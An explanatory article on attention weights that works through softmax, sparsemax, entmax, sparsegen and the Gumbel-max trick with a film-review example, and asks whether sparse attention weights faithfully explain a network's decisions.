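# Sparsemax and Gumbel-softmax attention, and whether sparse attention explains model decisions

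## What does attention do, and what would make it an explanation?

Attention is a neural network component that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average. The network computes new weights for each input, and the weights can also change between steps of a task. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced this form of attention for English-to-French translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks encoded a whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. Attention let the network use a different weighted average of the source positions for each word it produced.

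Three years later, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built the transformer, a network in which information moves between positions in a text only through attention (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). Transformers are still the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Attention assigns a weight to each position in the input. Sparsemax and Gumbel-softmax are two techniques for giving only a few positions any weight. This selectivity makes the weights look more like reasons for the network's decision, but it is an open question whether the selected positions explain that decision.

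### From scores to a weighted average

Suppose a network has to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and one review contains the words "wonderful", "funny", "film" and "the". The network has two vectors for each word, a key and a value, and a query vector for the current step of the computation. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes the query as the information a position needs, the key as the information another position offers, and the value as the content that goes into the average.

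The network compares the query with each key to get one attention score, z, per word. Bahdanau and colleagues computed the scores with a separate small neural network. The transformer uses less computation. It multiplies the query and the key entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. Without the division, the scores would grow with the length of the vectors, and the training signals passing through the next step would become very small.

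Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so they cannot serve directly as shares of attention. The standard way to convert them is softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The result p is the vector of attention weights. With scores of 1.2, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5, the four exponentials sum to 7.257, which gives the weights below.

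| Word | Score z | exp(z) | Attention weight p |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.457 |
| funny | 0.8 | 2.226 | 0.307 |
| film | 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.152 |
| the | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.084 |

The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores would not change them. The ratio between two weights depends only on the gap between their own scores. For example, "wonderful" gets about 1.5 times the weight of "funny" because exp(1.2 − 0.8) is about 1.5.

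The last step is to compute the weighted average, Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the value of word i. Real values are vectors with dozens or hundreds of entries. If each were a single number for how much praise the word conveys, say 1 for "wonderful", 0.5 for "funny" and 0 for the other two, the average would be 0.457 × 1 + 0.307 × 0.5, or about 0.61. Later parts of the network turn that result into a decision about the review.

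Softmax weights always lie in the simplex, the set of vectors of non-negative numbers that sum to one. For four words, the simplex is a tetrahedron. Each corner puts all the weight on one word, and each face gives one word zero weight. Softmax never reaches a corner or a face because exponentials are always greater than zero. Its support, the set of words with weight above zero, therefore always contains every word.

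Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, give a second description of softmax that makes this behaviour less mysterious. Among all points of the simplex, softmax picks the one that maximises the average score plus the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they spread:

softmax(z) = the p in the simplex that maximises Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

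In the example, putting all the weight on "wonderful" gives an average score of 1.2 and no entropy, for a total of 1.2. Four equal weights give an average score of only 0.4 but the maximum entropy, 1.386, for a total of 1.786. The softmax weights give a higher total than either, 1.982. The entropy term keeps every word's weight above zero. Replacing it with a different term gives different maps from scores to weights, including sparsemax.

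### Why not just take the largest weight?

The weights in the table are awkward to read as a list of reasons. "Wonderful" comes first but has less than half of the total. "The" gets 0.084 even though it has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, and "film" and "the" together account for almost a quarter. A reader could ignore every weight below some cut-off, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) describes as common practice when people want a sparse result. But a cut-off of 0.2 leaves two words and a cut-off of 0.1 leaves three, and nothing in the network determines which to use. If the reader applies the cut-off only afterwards, to tidy up the display, the network has already averaged all four values.

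Training the network to give irrelevant words very low scores reduces their weights but does not make them zero. Even a weight of 0.001 for "the" would require its score to fall from −0.5 to about −5, with the other scores unchanged.

As *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) explains, each word added to a text lowers the softmax weight of every word already in it. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weights approach an even distribution as the text grows, and the largest weight approaches zero. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) lists this effect as attention fading. If the review contained a hundred filler words, each with the same score as "the", the weight on "wonderful" would drop from 0.457 to about 0.049. The fillers would together hold 90 per cent of the attention, though each would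 have less than one per cent.

Giving the highest-scoring word a weight of one and all the others zero would make the answer easy to read, but the network could not then learn which word to choose through gradient descent, the usual training method. For the four words, the weights would be (1, 0, 0, 0), a corner of the simplex.

That method is gradient descent. It estimates how much the error would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly, and then moves each number in the direction that lowers the error. Say the network would do better with more weight on "funny". Under softmax, raising the score of "funny" from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts its weight from 0.307 to 0.328 and lowers that of "wonderful" from 0.457 to 0.443. The output shifts a little, the error shifts with it, and training can follow the slope. (The slope of a weight with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), here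 about 0.21.)

Under the take-the-largest rule, the same change of score has no effect, because "wonderful" still has the largest score. The output changes only when "funny" passes 1.2, and then it jumps. The derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. As a result, the parameters that produce the scores get no training signal, although layers after the choice still get one through the value of the chosen word. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) proposes a smooth stand-in for discrete choices to address the derivative problem.

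### Soft, sparse and hard attention

Researchers have responded to this dilemma in three broad ways, including soft and hard attention. Soft attention keeps softmax and its dense weights, averages over all the items, and is easy to train. Hard attention uses the selected items at full weight and ignores the rest, which makes it harder to train.

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) compared soft and hard attention in a network that writes captions for images. They noted that the softmax weights over regions of an image can be read in two ways. In soft attention, a weight is the relative importance of a region in a blend of all the regions. Hard attention treats the weight as the probability that the region is the right place to focus, so the network draws one region at random according to the weights and uses only that one.

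On the review, this kind of hard attention would pick "wonderful" in about 46 per cent of draws and "the" in about one in twelve. Each draw would pass on exactly 1, 0.5 or 0, but the average over many draws would again be 0.61, so the soft result is the expected value of the hard one.

To train the hard version, Xu and colleagues had to estimate the gradient from random samples, using a rule that reinforces choices followed by good captions. To reduce the noise in these estimates, they subtracted a running average. They also added a term that rewards spread-out weights and, for a random half of the images, used the soft weights in place of the sampled choice. Gumbel-softmax, a later method with the same goal, adds random noise to the scores and passes them through a softmax, which makes the choice nearly discrete while still allowing gradients to be computed in the ordinary way.

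Sparse attention sits between soft and hard attention. It is still a weighted average with no randomness, but it can set some weights to exactly zero and divide the total among the rest. Martins and Astudillo, who proposed sparsemax, called it "a compromise between soft and hard operations". Gradients reach the scores of the words that keep some weight, and there may be only a handful of these words, or even one.

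Here, "sparse attention" means that some attention weights are zero as a result of the scores. Engineers working on long texts often use the term to mean that the network restricts attention to selected blocks of text, frequently to save computation. The weights within those blocks may still come from a softmax and be dense.

### What the weights apply to

So far each key and value has belonged to a word, but in most networks they belong to a hidden state. A hidden state is the vector a network computes for a position, and it usually mixes information from several input words. The first attention model already worked this way. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one recurrent network over the source sentence from left to right and another from right to left, and joined their outputs at each position. Each word's vector therefore contained information about the whole sentence, with a strong emphasis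 on the word's neighbours.

Each transformer layer computes its queries, keys and values from the output of the layer below. From the second layer on, earlier attention has already mixed information from other positions into that output, so only the first layer's attention weights apply to vectors that each represent a single word and its position.

In the film review, the hidden state at "film" might therefore hold much of what "wonderful" and "funny" contributed further down, so the word "film" may be a poor description of its contents. The state's attention weight of 0.152 doesn't show how much of that share belongs to the word itself.

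The part of the original transformer that processes the source sentence has six layers, each with eight parallel attention mechanisms (called heads), so there are 48 sets of weights to inspect for every word. Each layer also has direct connections that add a position's existing vector to the new result, so information at that position can reach higher layers without passing through any attention weight.

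### Plausible and faithful explanations

Whether attention weights of any kind explain a decision depends on what we require of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

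A hypothetical system illustrates the gap between a convincing explanation and a faithful one. It accompanies each decision with a heat map that highlights the supposedly important words in the text. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A user who sees "wonderful" and "funny" highlighted in a review will find the explanation sensible, although the highlighting has no connection to how the model classified the review. The user may even make better decisions with the tool, because highlighted punctuation signals an error. So neither users' approval nor their success at a task establishes that an explanation is faithful.

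A correct explanation can also look wrong. Kadem and Zheng (2026) observe in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that a model may solve a problem by a method quite unlike a person's, and a correct account of that method could strike people as odd. For example, if a classifier relied on the word "the", highlighting "the" would be correct even though it would look like a mistake.

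Plausibility is enough for some purposes, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that confusing it with faithfulness can do harm. Their example is a judge who consults a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation given for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Testing for it means experimenting on the model itself, such as by removing words and checking whether the output changes. Since any explanation simplifies, they prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which models and inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Barez and colleagues still list among the field's problems that its evaluation practices favor persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

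### The claim about sparse attention

Since attention was introduced, researchers have hoped it could explain model decisions. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights to show which source words were more important for each translated word, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Martins and Astudillo proposed that sparse attention, which sets some weights to exactly zero, could make a model more interpretable by identifying which of a group of variables are potentially relevant for a decision. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) later made explicit and tested the underlying assumption that if only a few attention weights are non-zero, one can trace the decision to a few inputs.

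An attention weight of exactly zero removes a value from the weighted average, whatever the value contains. Softmax can't do this because its weights are always positive. Using the nonzero weights to identify the words behind a decision requires further assumptions. First, the hidden state at a selected position must mainly represent the word at that position. Second, information from the omitted words must not reach the output by another path, such as a different head, another layer or the direct connections between layers. Third, if the sizes of the remaining weights are to be meaningful, a word with a weight of 0.6 should matter more to the outcome than a word with 0.2, which also depends on what their values contain and how the rest of the network uses them.

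## How does sparsemax turn scores into exact zeros?

Sparsemax replaces softmax at the step that turns scores into weights and leaves the rest of attention unchanged. Martins and Astudillo defined the new map as the point of the simplex that lies closest to the vector of scores:

sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that minimises Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)²

This operation is called a Euclidean projection because "closest" means closest in ordinary straight-line distance. The film review has scores of 1.2 for "wonderful", 0.8 for "funny", 0.1 for "film" and −0.5 for "the", and the nearest point of the simplex is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the scores is 0.76, compared with 0.94 for the corner that puts all the weight on "wonderful" and 1.14 for the softmax weights. The weighted average of the values rises from 0.61 with softmax to 0.85 with sparsemax, because "film" and "the", whose values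 are 0, no longer receive any weight.

The two-item case shows why projection readily produces zeros. With two items, the simplex is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With scores of (t, 0), if t is between −1 and 1, a perpendicular from the scores meets the segment, and the first item gets a weight of (t + 1)/2. For every t above 1, the perpendicular misses the segment and the nearest point is its endpoint, (1, 0), so the second item gets a weight of exactly zero. Softmax gives the first item 0.731 at t = 1 and 0.953 at t = 3, but never reaches 1. With four items, large regions of possible scores project onto each of the faces, edges and corners of the tetrahedron, so exact zeros are common.

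### From the nearest point to a threshold

The definition doesn't yet tell us how to compute the weights. For that, Martins and Astudillo used Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising something under constraints. It attaches an extra number to each constraint. Let τ belong to the requirement that the weights sum to one, and let μᵢ belong to the requirement that pᵢ is not negative. At the minimum, the derivative of

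½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)² + τ(Σᵢ pᵢ − 1) − Σᵢ μᵢpᵢ

with respect to each weight must be zero, which gives pᵢ = zᵢ − τ + μᵢ. The method also requires that μᵢ is never negative and that μᵢpᵢ = 0, so at least one of the two is zero for every item.

That leaves two cases. If an item has a positive weight, then μᵢ = 0 and the weight is zᵢ − τ. If its weight is zero, then μᵢ = τ − zᵢ, and since μᵢ cannot be negative, the score must be at or below τ. A single formula covers both:

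pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0)

Sparsemax therefore subtracts the same threshold, τ, from every score and replaces negative results with zero. It chooses τ so that the resulting weights sum to one. Only one value of τ works, because the total falls steadily as τ rises. For the review, τ = 0 would give a total of 2.1, τ = 1 would give 0.2, and τ = 0.5 gives exactly 1.

Under sparsemax, the difference in weight between two surviving items equals the difference in their scores, whereas under softmax the score difference fixes the ratio of the weights. "Wonderful" therefore leads "funny" by 0.4 in both score and weight. An item whose score is 1 or more below the highest score always gets zero weight, because the top item's weight, z − τ, cannot exceed 1. "Film" scores 1.1 below "wonderful", so it had to get zero weight.

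Adding a hundred filler words with the same score as "the" cut the softmax weight of "wonderful" from 0.457 to about 0.049, but it doesn't change the sparsemax weights of the original words, because the fillers all fall below the threshold τ. But this depends on the scores. If the hundred fillers each scored 0.6, they would raise τ to about 0.598, and each would get a weight of about 0.002. If every item has the same score, sparsemax gives them all equal weight, as softmax does.

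### Computing the threshold

If the support were known, τ would follow at once. The surviving weights sum to one, so adding up zᵢ − τ over the support S gives

τ = (Σ_{i in S} zᵢ − 1) / |S|

where |S| is the number of items in the support. Sparsemax never gives a lower-scoring item more weight than a higher-scoring one, so the support must consist of the k highest scores for some k. The algorithm sorts the scores from high to low and computes, for each k, the threshold that would apply if the top k items survived. It keeps the largest k for which the k-th score is still above its own candidate threshold.

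| k | k-th highest score | Sum of top k scores | Candidate threshold | Score above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 (wonderful) | 1.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 (funny) | 2.0 | 0.5 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 (film) | 2.1 | 0.367 | no |
| 4 | −0.5 (the) | 1.6 | 0.15 | no |

Here k = 2 and τ = 0.5, so the nonzero weights are 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Sorting K scores takes time proportional to K log K, and faster methods take time proportional to K. But Martins and Astudillo suspected that sparsemax would suit graphics processors (GPUs) less well than softmax, which needs only a running sum. Ten years later, Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *AdaSplash-2*, still describe sorting as slow on a GPU and hard to combine with the rest of the attention computation.

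Their alternative searches for τ directly. The search can start between the highest score minus 1 and the highest score minus 1/K, since τ always lies in that range. To get a first guess, the program sorts the scores into a few bins as it computes them, then solves for the threshold as if every score sat at the lower edge of its bin. With eight bins, the guess for the review is about 0.39. Gonçalves and colleagues proved that the guess is never above the true threshold and is off by less than the width of a bin, here 0.125. One or two rounds of correction are then usually enough.

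### Which scores receive a gradient?

A network can only learn to use sparsemax if small changes in the scores change the weights. With softmax, a small change in any score changes the weights. Small changes have no effect if the item with the largest score simply gets all the weight. With sparsemax, small changes in the scores of some items change the weights, but small changes in the scores of others do not.

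The relevant quantity is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that contains, for every pair of items, how fast the weight of item i changes when the score of item j changes. For an item in the support, the weight is zᵢ − τ. Raising the score of a surviving item by a small amount raises τ by 1/|S| of that amount, as the formula for τ shows. So when i and j are both in the support, the slope is 1 − 1/|S| if they are the same item and −1/|S| if they are different. In every other case it is zero. The example has two survivors, so its Jacobian is:

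| | Score of "wonderful" | Score of "funny" | Score of "film" | Score of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "wonderful" | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "funny" | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "film" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the score of "funny" from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the threshold to 0.55 and the weights to (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). The same change under softmax moves the weight of "funny" by only 0.021. Raising the score of "film" from 0.1 to 0.2 changes none of the sparsemax weights.

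The slopes don't exist at the exact points where an item enters or leaves the support, but these points rarely matter in training. As *Efficient Marginalization of Discrete and Structured Latent Variables via Sparsity* (2020) observes, a small change to the scores almost never alters the support. At those points, a program can use the slopes from either side.

Training works backwards through this table, from the weights to the scores. Let gᵢ be the slope of the error with respect to the weight of item i. The slope of the error with respect to a surviving score is then gᵢ minus the average of g over the support, and for an excluded score it is zero. The backward computation takes little work because it involves only the survivors, but it provides no direct signal about the excluded words. Suppose that "film" had a value of 2 and that a higher output would reduce the error. Under softmax,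 the output would rise by about 0.165 for each unit of increase in the score of "film", so training would raise that score. Under sparsemax the slope is zero, so training would not directly raise the score, even though including "film" would have helped.

When the support contains only one item, that item's slope is 1 − 1/1 = 0, so no score receives any gradient from that example. Sparsemax then behaves like the take-the-largest rule.

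In sparsemax, the gradient signal stays strong for every item with a nonzero weight, however small that weight becomes. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, point out that the sparsemax Jacobian is the same for weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5, 0), since it depends only on which items have nonzero weights. In softmax, when an item's weight is 0.01, the slope of that weight with respect to the item's score is also about 0.01. In sparsemax, the slope doesn't shrink with the weight and becomes zero only when the item drops out.

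### Can an excluded item come back?

The answer depends on where the scores come from. In the simplest arrangement, each score is itself one of the adjustable numbers, and no network computes it. The slopes for the surviving scores always add up to zero, because each is a difference from their average. A step of plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the survivors' scores unchanged. If they all stay above τ, then τ stays where it was. If one falls below τ, the threshold rises. It can never go down, and the excluded scores never move, so an excluded item is out for good. (Optimisers that rescale the step for each score separately can upset this balance, but they still have no gradient with which to raise an excluded score.)

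Dong and Arık (2023), in *SLM*, ran into this problem when they used sparsemax to select a model's input columns. They learned one score per column and applied the same selection to every row. On a dataset of 1,000 samples with 100 columns, the support shrank to well below 10 columns within 15 passes through the data. They call this support collapse and attribute it to the gaps between the remaining scores, which can grow without limit and push more and more columns below the threshold. Rescaling the scores at every step kept the support at exactly 30 columns and let excluded columns enter it again.

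It is sometimes useful for a weight to stay at zero. In *SSN*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used a variant of sparsemax to choose one of three methods for normalising (rescaling) the signals in each layer of an image model. They wanted the network to stop switching between methods, so they considered it an advantage that a weight would not "wake up" after reaching zero.

A word with zero weight can return more easily in attention because the network computes scores from queries and keys, using parameters shared across all words and texts. "Film" may get no gradient in this review, but it may be in the support in another, and the resulting parameter changes will alter its score here too. The hidden state at "film" can also change through other attention heads or through direct connections between layers. To return, "film" needs a score above the threshold of 0.5, or the threshold has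 to fall below 0.1, which would happen if the scores of "wonderful" and "funny" each dropped by more than 0.4.

Either way, the word would return only as a side effect of something else the network learned. Someone reading the final weights as reasons therefore can't tell whether a word with zero weight is irrelevant or dropped out early in training, before the network could learn to use it.

Researchers disagree about how much this hurts in practice. Zhou, Fritz and Keuper (2024), in *MultiMax*, criticise sparse alternatives to softmax because they "often suffer from poor gradient signal", which makes training unstable, and because they tend to concentrate on one item when several are relevant. But softmax has a similar problem once its weights become sharp, so weak gradients are partly a result of selectivity, whichever map produces it. The softmax temperature T divides the scores before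 the softmax, so a low T exaggerates the differences between them. In their test of an image classifier, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 cut accuracy from 79.9 to 5.1 per cent.

### Between softmax and sparsemax

Softmax maximises the average score plus the entropy of the weights, and sparsemax solves nearly the same problem. To put it in the same form, multiply out the squared distance and drop the part that depends only on the scores. Minimising the distance is then the same as maximising Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ − ½Σᵢ pᵢ². Because the weights sum to one, this differs only by a constant from

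Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The second term is the Gini entropy, another measure of how evenly the weights are spread. For the review, the total is 1.29 with the sparsemax weights, 1.2 with all the weight on "wonderful", and 1.10 with the softmax weights.

The two entropies differ in how fast they increase as an item's weight rises from zero. The entropy in softmax has an infinite slope at zero, so every item gets some weight, however low its score. The Gini entropy has a slope of only ½ at zero, so a low enough score outweighs the gain in entropy, and the item's best weight is exactly zero.

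Peters and colleagues used this connection to build a whole family of maps, entmax, with a parameter α. They replaced the entropy with a formula from the physicist Constantino Tsallis:

Σⱼ (pⱼ − pⱼ^α) / (α(α − 1))

At α = 2 this is the Gini entropy, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the entropy in softmax. For any α above 1 the slope at zero is finite, so the map can produce zeros. The weights again come from a cut-off, here written c:

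pᵢ = [(α − 1) · max(zᵢ − c, 0)]^(1/(α − 1))

With α = 2, the exponent is 1 and c is the sparsemax threshold. With α = 1.5, the weight is the square of half the score's distance above the threshold. Finding c then requires solving a quadratic equation for each candidate support, rather than the linear equation in sparsemax. Peters and colleagues gave an exact sorting algorithm for this case as well. For most other values of α, a program has to search for c by repeatedly halving an interval.

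In the example, three words survive at α = 1.5, and the cut-off is about −0.361.

| Word | Score | Softmax (α = 1) | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1.2 | 0.457 | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| funny | 0.8 | 0.307 | 0.337 | 0.300 |
| film | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.053 | 0 |
| the | −0.5 | 0.084 | 0 | 0 |

"Film" now has a small weight and receives a gradient. The slope of its weight with respect to its own score is about 0.20. In 1.5-entmax, this slope shrinks smoothly to zero as an item's weight does, whereas in sparsemax it drops to zero suddenly when the item leaves the support. Once an item is out, its gradient is zero for every α above 1. Because the slopes of 1.5-entmax also depend on the sizes of the surviving weights, Peters and colleagues suggest that they may be more informative than those of sparsemax.

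The table gives a reason to be careful about reading the support as a list of reasons. The scores are the same in all three columns, but the support contains four, three or two words depending on a number the designer usually picks before training. A network would adapt its scores to its map during training, but the designer's choice would still affect how many words the support contains.

Peters and colleagues tested the family in networks that translate sentences and inflect words (producing "drawn" from "draw", for example). They describe sparse attention as more interpretable without losing accuracy, but their inflection results were mixed. With a softmax output layer, switching from softmax to sparsemax attention lowered accuracy from 93.15 to 90.98 per cent on the larger training sets and raised it from 82.55 to 83.13 per cent on the smaller ones. With a sparse output layer, the choice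 of attention changed average accuracy by less than half a point.

### Controlling how many items survive

Another way to adjust sparsity is to keep the sparsemax formula and change the scale of the scores. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed a map called sparsegen, which subtracts a second term from the squared distance. In its simplest version, which uses the scores as they are, it finds the p in the simplex that minimises

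Σᵢ (pᵢ − zᵢ)² − λ Σᵢ pᵢ²

where λ is a number below 1. A positive λ rewards large individual weights, and therefore uneven ones. Multiplying out the square gives (1 − λ)Σᵢ pᵢ² − 2Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ, plus a part that doesn't depend on p. Dividing by 1 − λ, which is positive, leaves the minimum in the same place, and the result is the squared distance between p and z/(1 − λ), up to a constant. So

sparsegen(z) = sparsemax(z / (1 − λ))

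The quantity 1 − λ works as a temperature. As λ approaches 1, the scores spread further apart and fewer items receive nonzero weight. As λ becomes more negative, the weights become more even.

| λ | wonderful | funny | film | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| −1 | 0.583 | 0.383 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 0 (sparsemax) | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
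| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.6 the scores are multiplied by 2.5, which stretches the gap between the top two words from 0.4 to exactly 1, so only "wonderful" keeps a nonzero weight. Softmax would need a temperature of zero to give one word all the weight. A large enough λ always leaves a single item unless several tie for the highest score, because tied items always get equal weights.

Sparsegen controls sparsity with a single parameter, λ, which is convenient for experiments. Meister and colleagues later used it to test whether sparser attention is more interpretable. However, a network that computes its own scores can scale them up or down during training, and so partly or wholly undo the designer's choice of λ.

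In text, the reasons for a decision often come in phrases, but sparsemax ignores word order and may pick scattered words. Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, addressed this with fusedmax, which penalizes differences between the weights of neighbouring words. It tends to select unbroken stretches of text and give every word in a stretch the same weight. They proved that fusedmax is equivalent to smoothing the scores along the sentence and then applying sparsemax. If the four words of the example stood next to each other in that order, a penalty strength of 0.1 would change the weights to (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0), and a strength of 0.4 would change them to (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0).

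A more recent interpretation connects sparsemax to kernel regression, which predicts a value by averaging known values at nearby points. The kernel is the curve that determines how quickly a point's influence falls with distance. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) showed that, when queries and keys all have length one, softmax attention uses a bell-shaped Gaussian kernel, which never reaches zero. Sparsemax uses the Epanechnikov kernel, an upside-down parabola cut off where it meets zero, and 1.5-entmax uses the square of such a parabola. The threshold τ then corresponds to a radius around the query. Keys outside the radius get zero weight, and the radius adapts to the scores so that the weights sum to one.

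### The first test in an attention network

Martins and Astudillo tried sparsemax attention on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. They used the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,000 sentence pairs labeled by people. One recurrent network read the premise and another read the hypothesis. The attention mechanism used the hypothesis's final hidden state as its query and averaged the premise's hidden states. A last layer combined this average with the hypothesis's final state to choose a label.

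The experiment compared four versions of the system. One had no attention and used the final state of the premise. Another, the logistic version, gave each word an independent weight between 0 and 1, and the weights did not have to sum to 1.

| System | Development accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attention | 81.84 | 80.99 |
| Logistic attention | 82.11 | 80.84 |
| Softmax attention | 82.86 | 82.08 |
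| Sparsemax attention | 82.52 | 82.20 |

Sparsemax beats softmax by 0.12 percentage points on the test set. That is roughly 12 pairs, since the test set has about 10,000 according to *Natural Language Inference by Tree-Based Convolution and Heuristic Matching* (2015). In a sample that size, chance alone would move an accuracy near 82 per cent by about 0.4 points, and softmax was ahead on the development set. When Niculae and Blondel repeated the comparison with the same code and method, they got 81.66 per cent for softmax, 82.39 for sparsemax and 82.41 for fusedmax. Together the two experiments suggest that a network of this kind can give zero attention weight to most of the premise without losing accuracy, but they are too small to show that doing so improves accuracy.

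Martins and Astudillo based their case for interpretability on four sentence pairs from an earlier paper on the same task, all of which the system had classified correctly. In one pair, the premise describes a boy who rides a camel through a crowd while talking on the phone, and the hypothesis is that a boy is riding an animal. Only "rides", "on" and "camel" received non-zero weight. Martins and Astudillo described the selected words as key to the final decision, which seems right for this pair.

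In another, less clear pair, the premise describes a young girl in a pink coat playing with a yellow toy golf club, and the hypothesis is that a girl is wearing a blue jacket. The network selected "a pink coat", but also "yellow", which describes the golf club. Perhaps the network was matching colours regardless of what they described, or perhaps "yellow" made no difference to the answer. Removing the word and running the network again could have helped to find out, but Martins and Astudillo did not test whether the selected words were a faithful explanation. Niculae and Blondel also relied on examples. For the hypothesis "No one is dancing", they praised fusedmax for identifying the segment "band is playing" in a premise that later mentions people dancing to the music. The segment is meaningful, but "dancing" contradicts the hypothesis more directly.

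The network's design gives a further reason for doubt. The premise network processes words from left to right, so the hidden state at "camel" can also contain information from every earlier word. The final state of the premise is also the starting state of the hypothesis network, whose own final state goes straight to the last layer. A premise word with an attention weight of exactly zero can therefore still affect the label through these final states. They may carry a good deal of information, since the version without attention used only them and still reached 80.99 per cent.

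## How does Gumbel-softmax make a discrete choice trainable?

Sparsemax usually still blends several items. In the film review, it gives "wonderful" a weight of 0.7 and "funny" 0.3. Some networks need a single item, such as one action to take or one symbol to store. Hard attention picks one word at random, using the softmax weights as probabilities. Gumbel-softmax lets ordinary gradient descent train a network that makes random choices like this. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) named the method. *The Concrete Distribution* introduced it independently in the same year, with "Concrete" short for "continuous relaxation of discrete".

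### Why a random choice has no useful gradient

Suppose the correct output for the review is 1, and the error is the squared distance from it. The words have values of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the error is 0 if the network picks "wonderful", 0.25 if it picks "funny", and 1 if it picks "film" or "the". If f(i) is the error after picking word i, the expected error is Σᵢ pᵢ f(i), or about 0.313 with the softmax weights of 0.457, 0.307, 0.152 and 0.084.

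The expected error changes smoothly with the scores. Its slope with respect to the score of word k is pₖ × (f(k) − expected error). For "funny" this is 0.307 × (0.25 − 0.313), or about −0.019, so raising the score of "funny" slightly would reduce the expected error slightly.

Computing this slope exactly requires the value of f for every word, so the rest of the network has to run once per word. This is practical for four words, but one of the networks that Jang and colleagues trained makes 20 choices among ten options each, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. Training therefore has to estimate the slope from one draw or a few.

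The backward computation can't adjust the scores through a single draw. If the network draws "funny", the weights are (0, 1, 0, 0). A small change in the scores changes the probability of that draw but not the weights themselves, so their slope is zero.

### The Gumbel-max trick

The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the scores. For each word, a program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and converts it into noise:

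Gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Noise produced this way follows the Gumbel distribution. For instance, if u is 0.405, 0.666, 0.259 and 0.512 for the four words, the noise is about (0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.4). The program adds the noise to the scores and picks the word with the highest total.

| Word | Score z | Noise G | Perturbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| funny | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
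| film | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| the | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

"Funny" is selected in this draw, although "wonderful" has the higher score. Each word is selected with exactly its softmax probability. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the short proof.

The formula for the noise implies that Gᵢ is below a number x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). The perturbed score of word i is therefore below m with probability exp(−exp(zᵢ − m)). Taking the derivative with respect to m gives the density of the perturbed score of word k at m, which is exp(zₖ − m) · exp(−exp(zₖ − m)). Word k wins with a total of m if its own perturbed score equals m and all the others are lower. The noise is independent across words, so we can multiply these terms and then integrate over every possible m:

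P(k wins) = ∫ exp(zₖ − m) · exp(−Σᵢ exp(zᵢ − m)) dm

Now let Z = Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) and substitute y = exp(−m), which runs from 0 to infinity:

P(k wins) = exp(zₖ) ∫ exp(−Zy) dy = exp(zₖ) / Z

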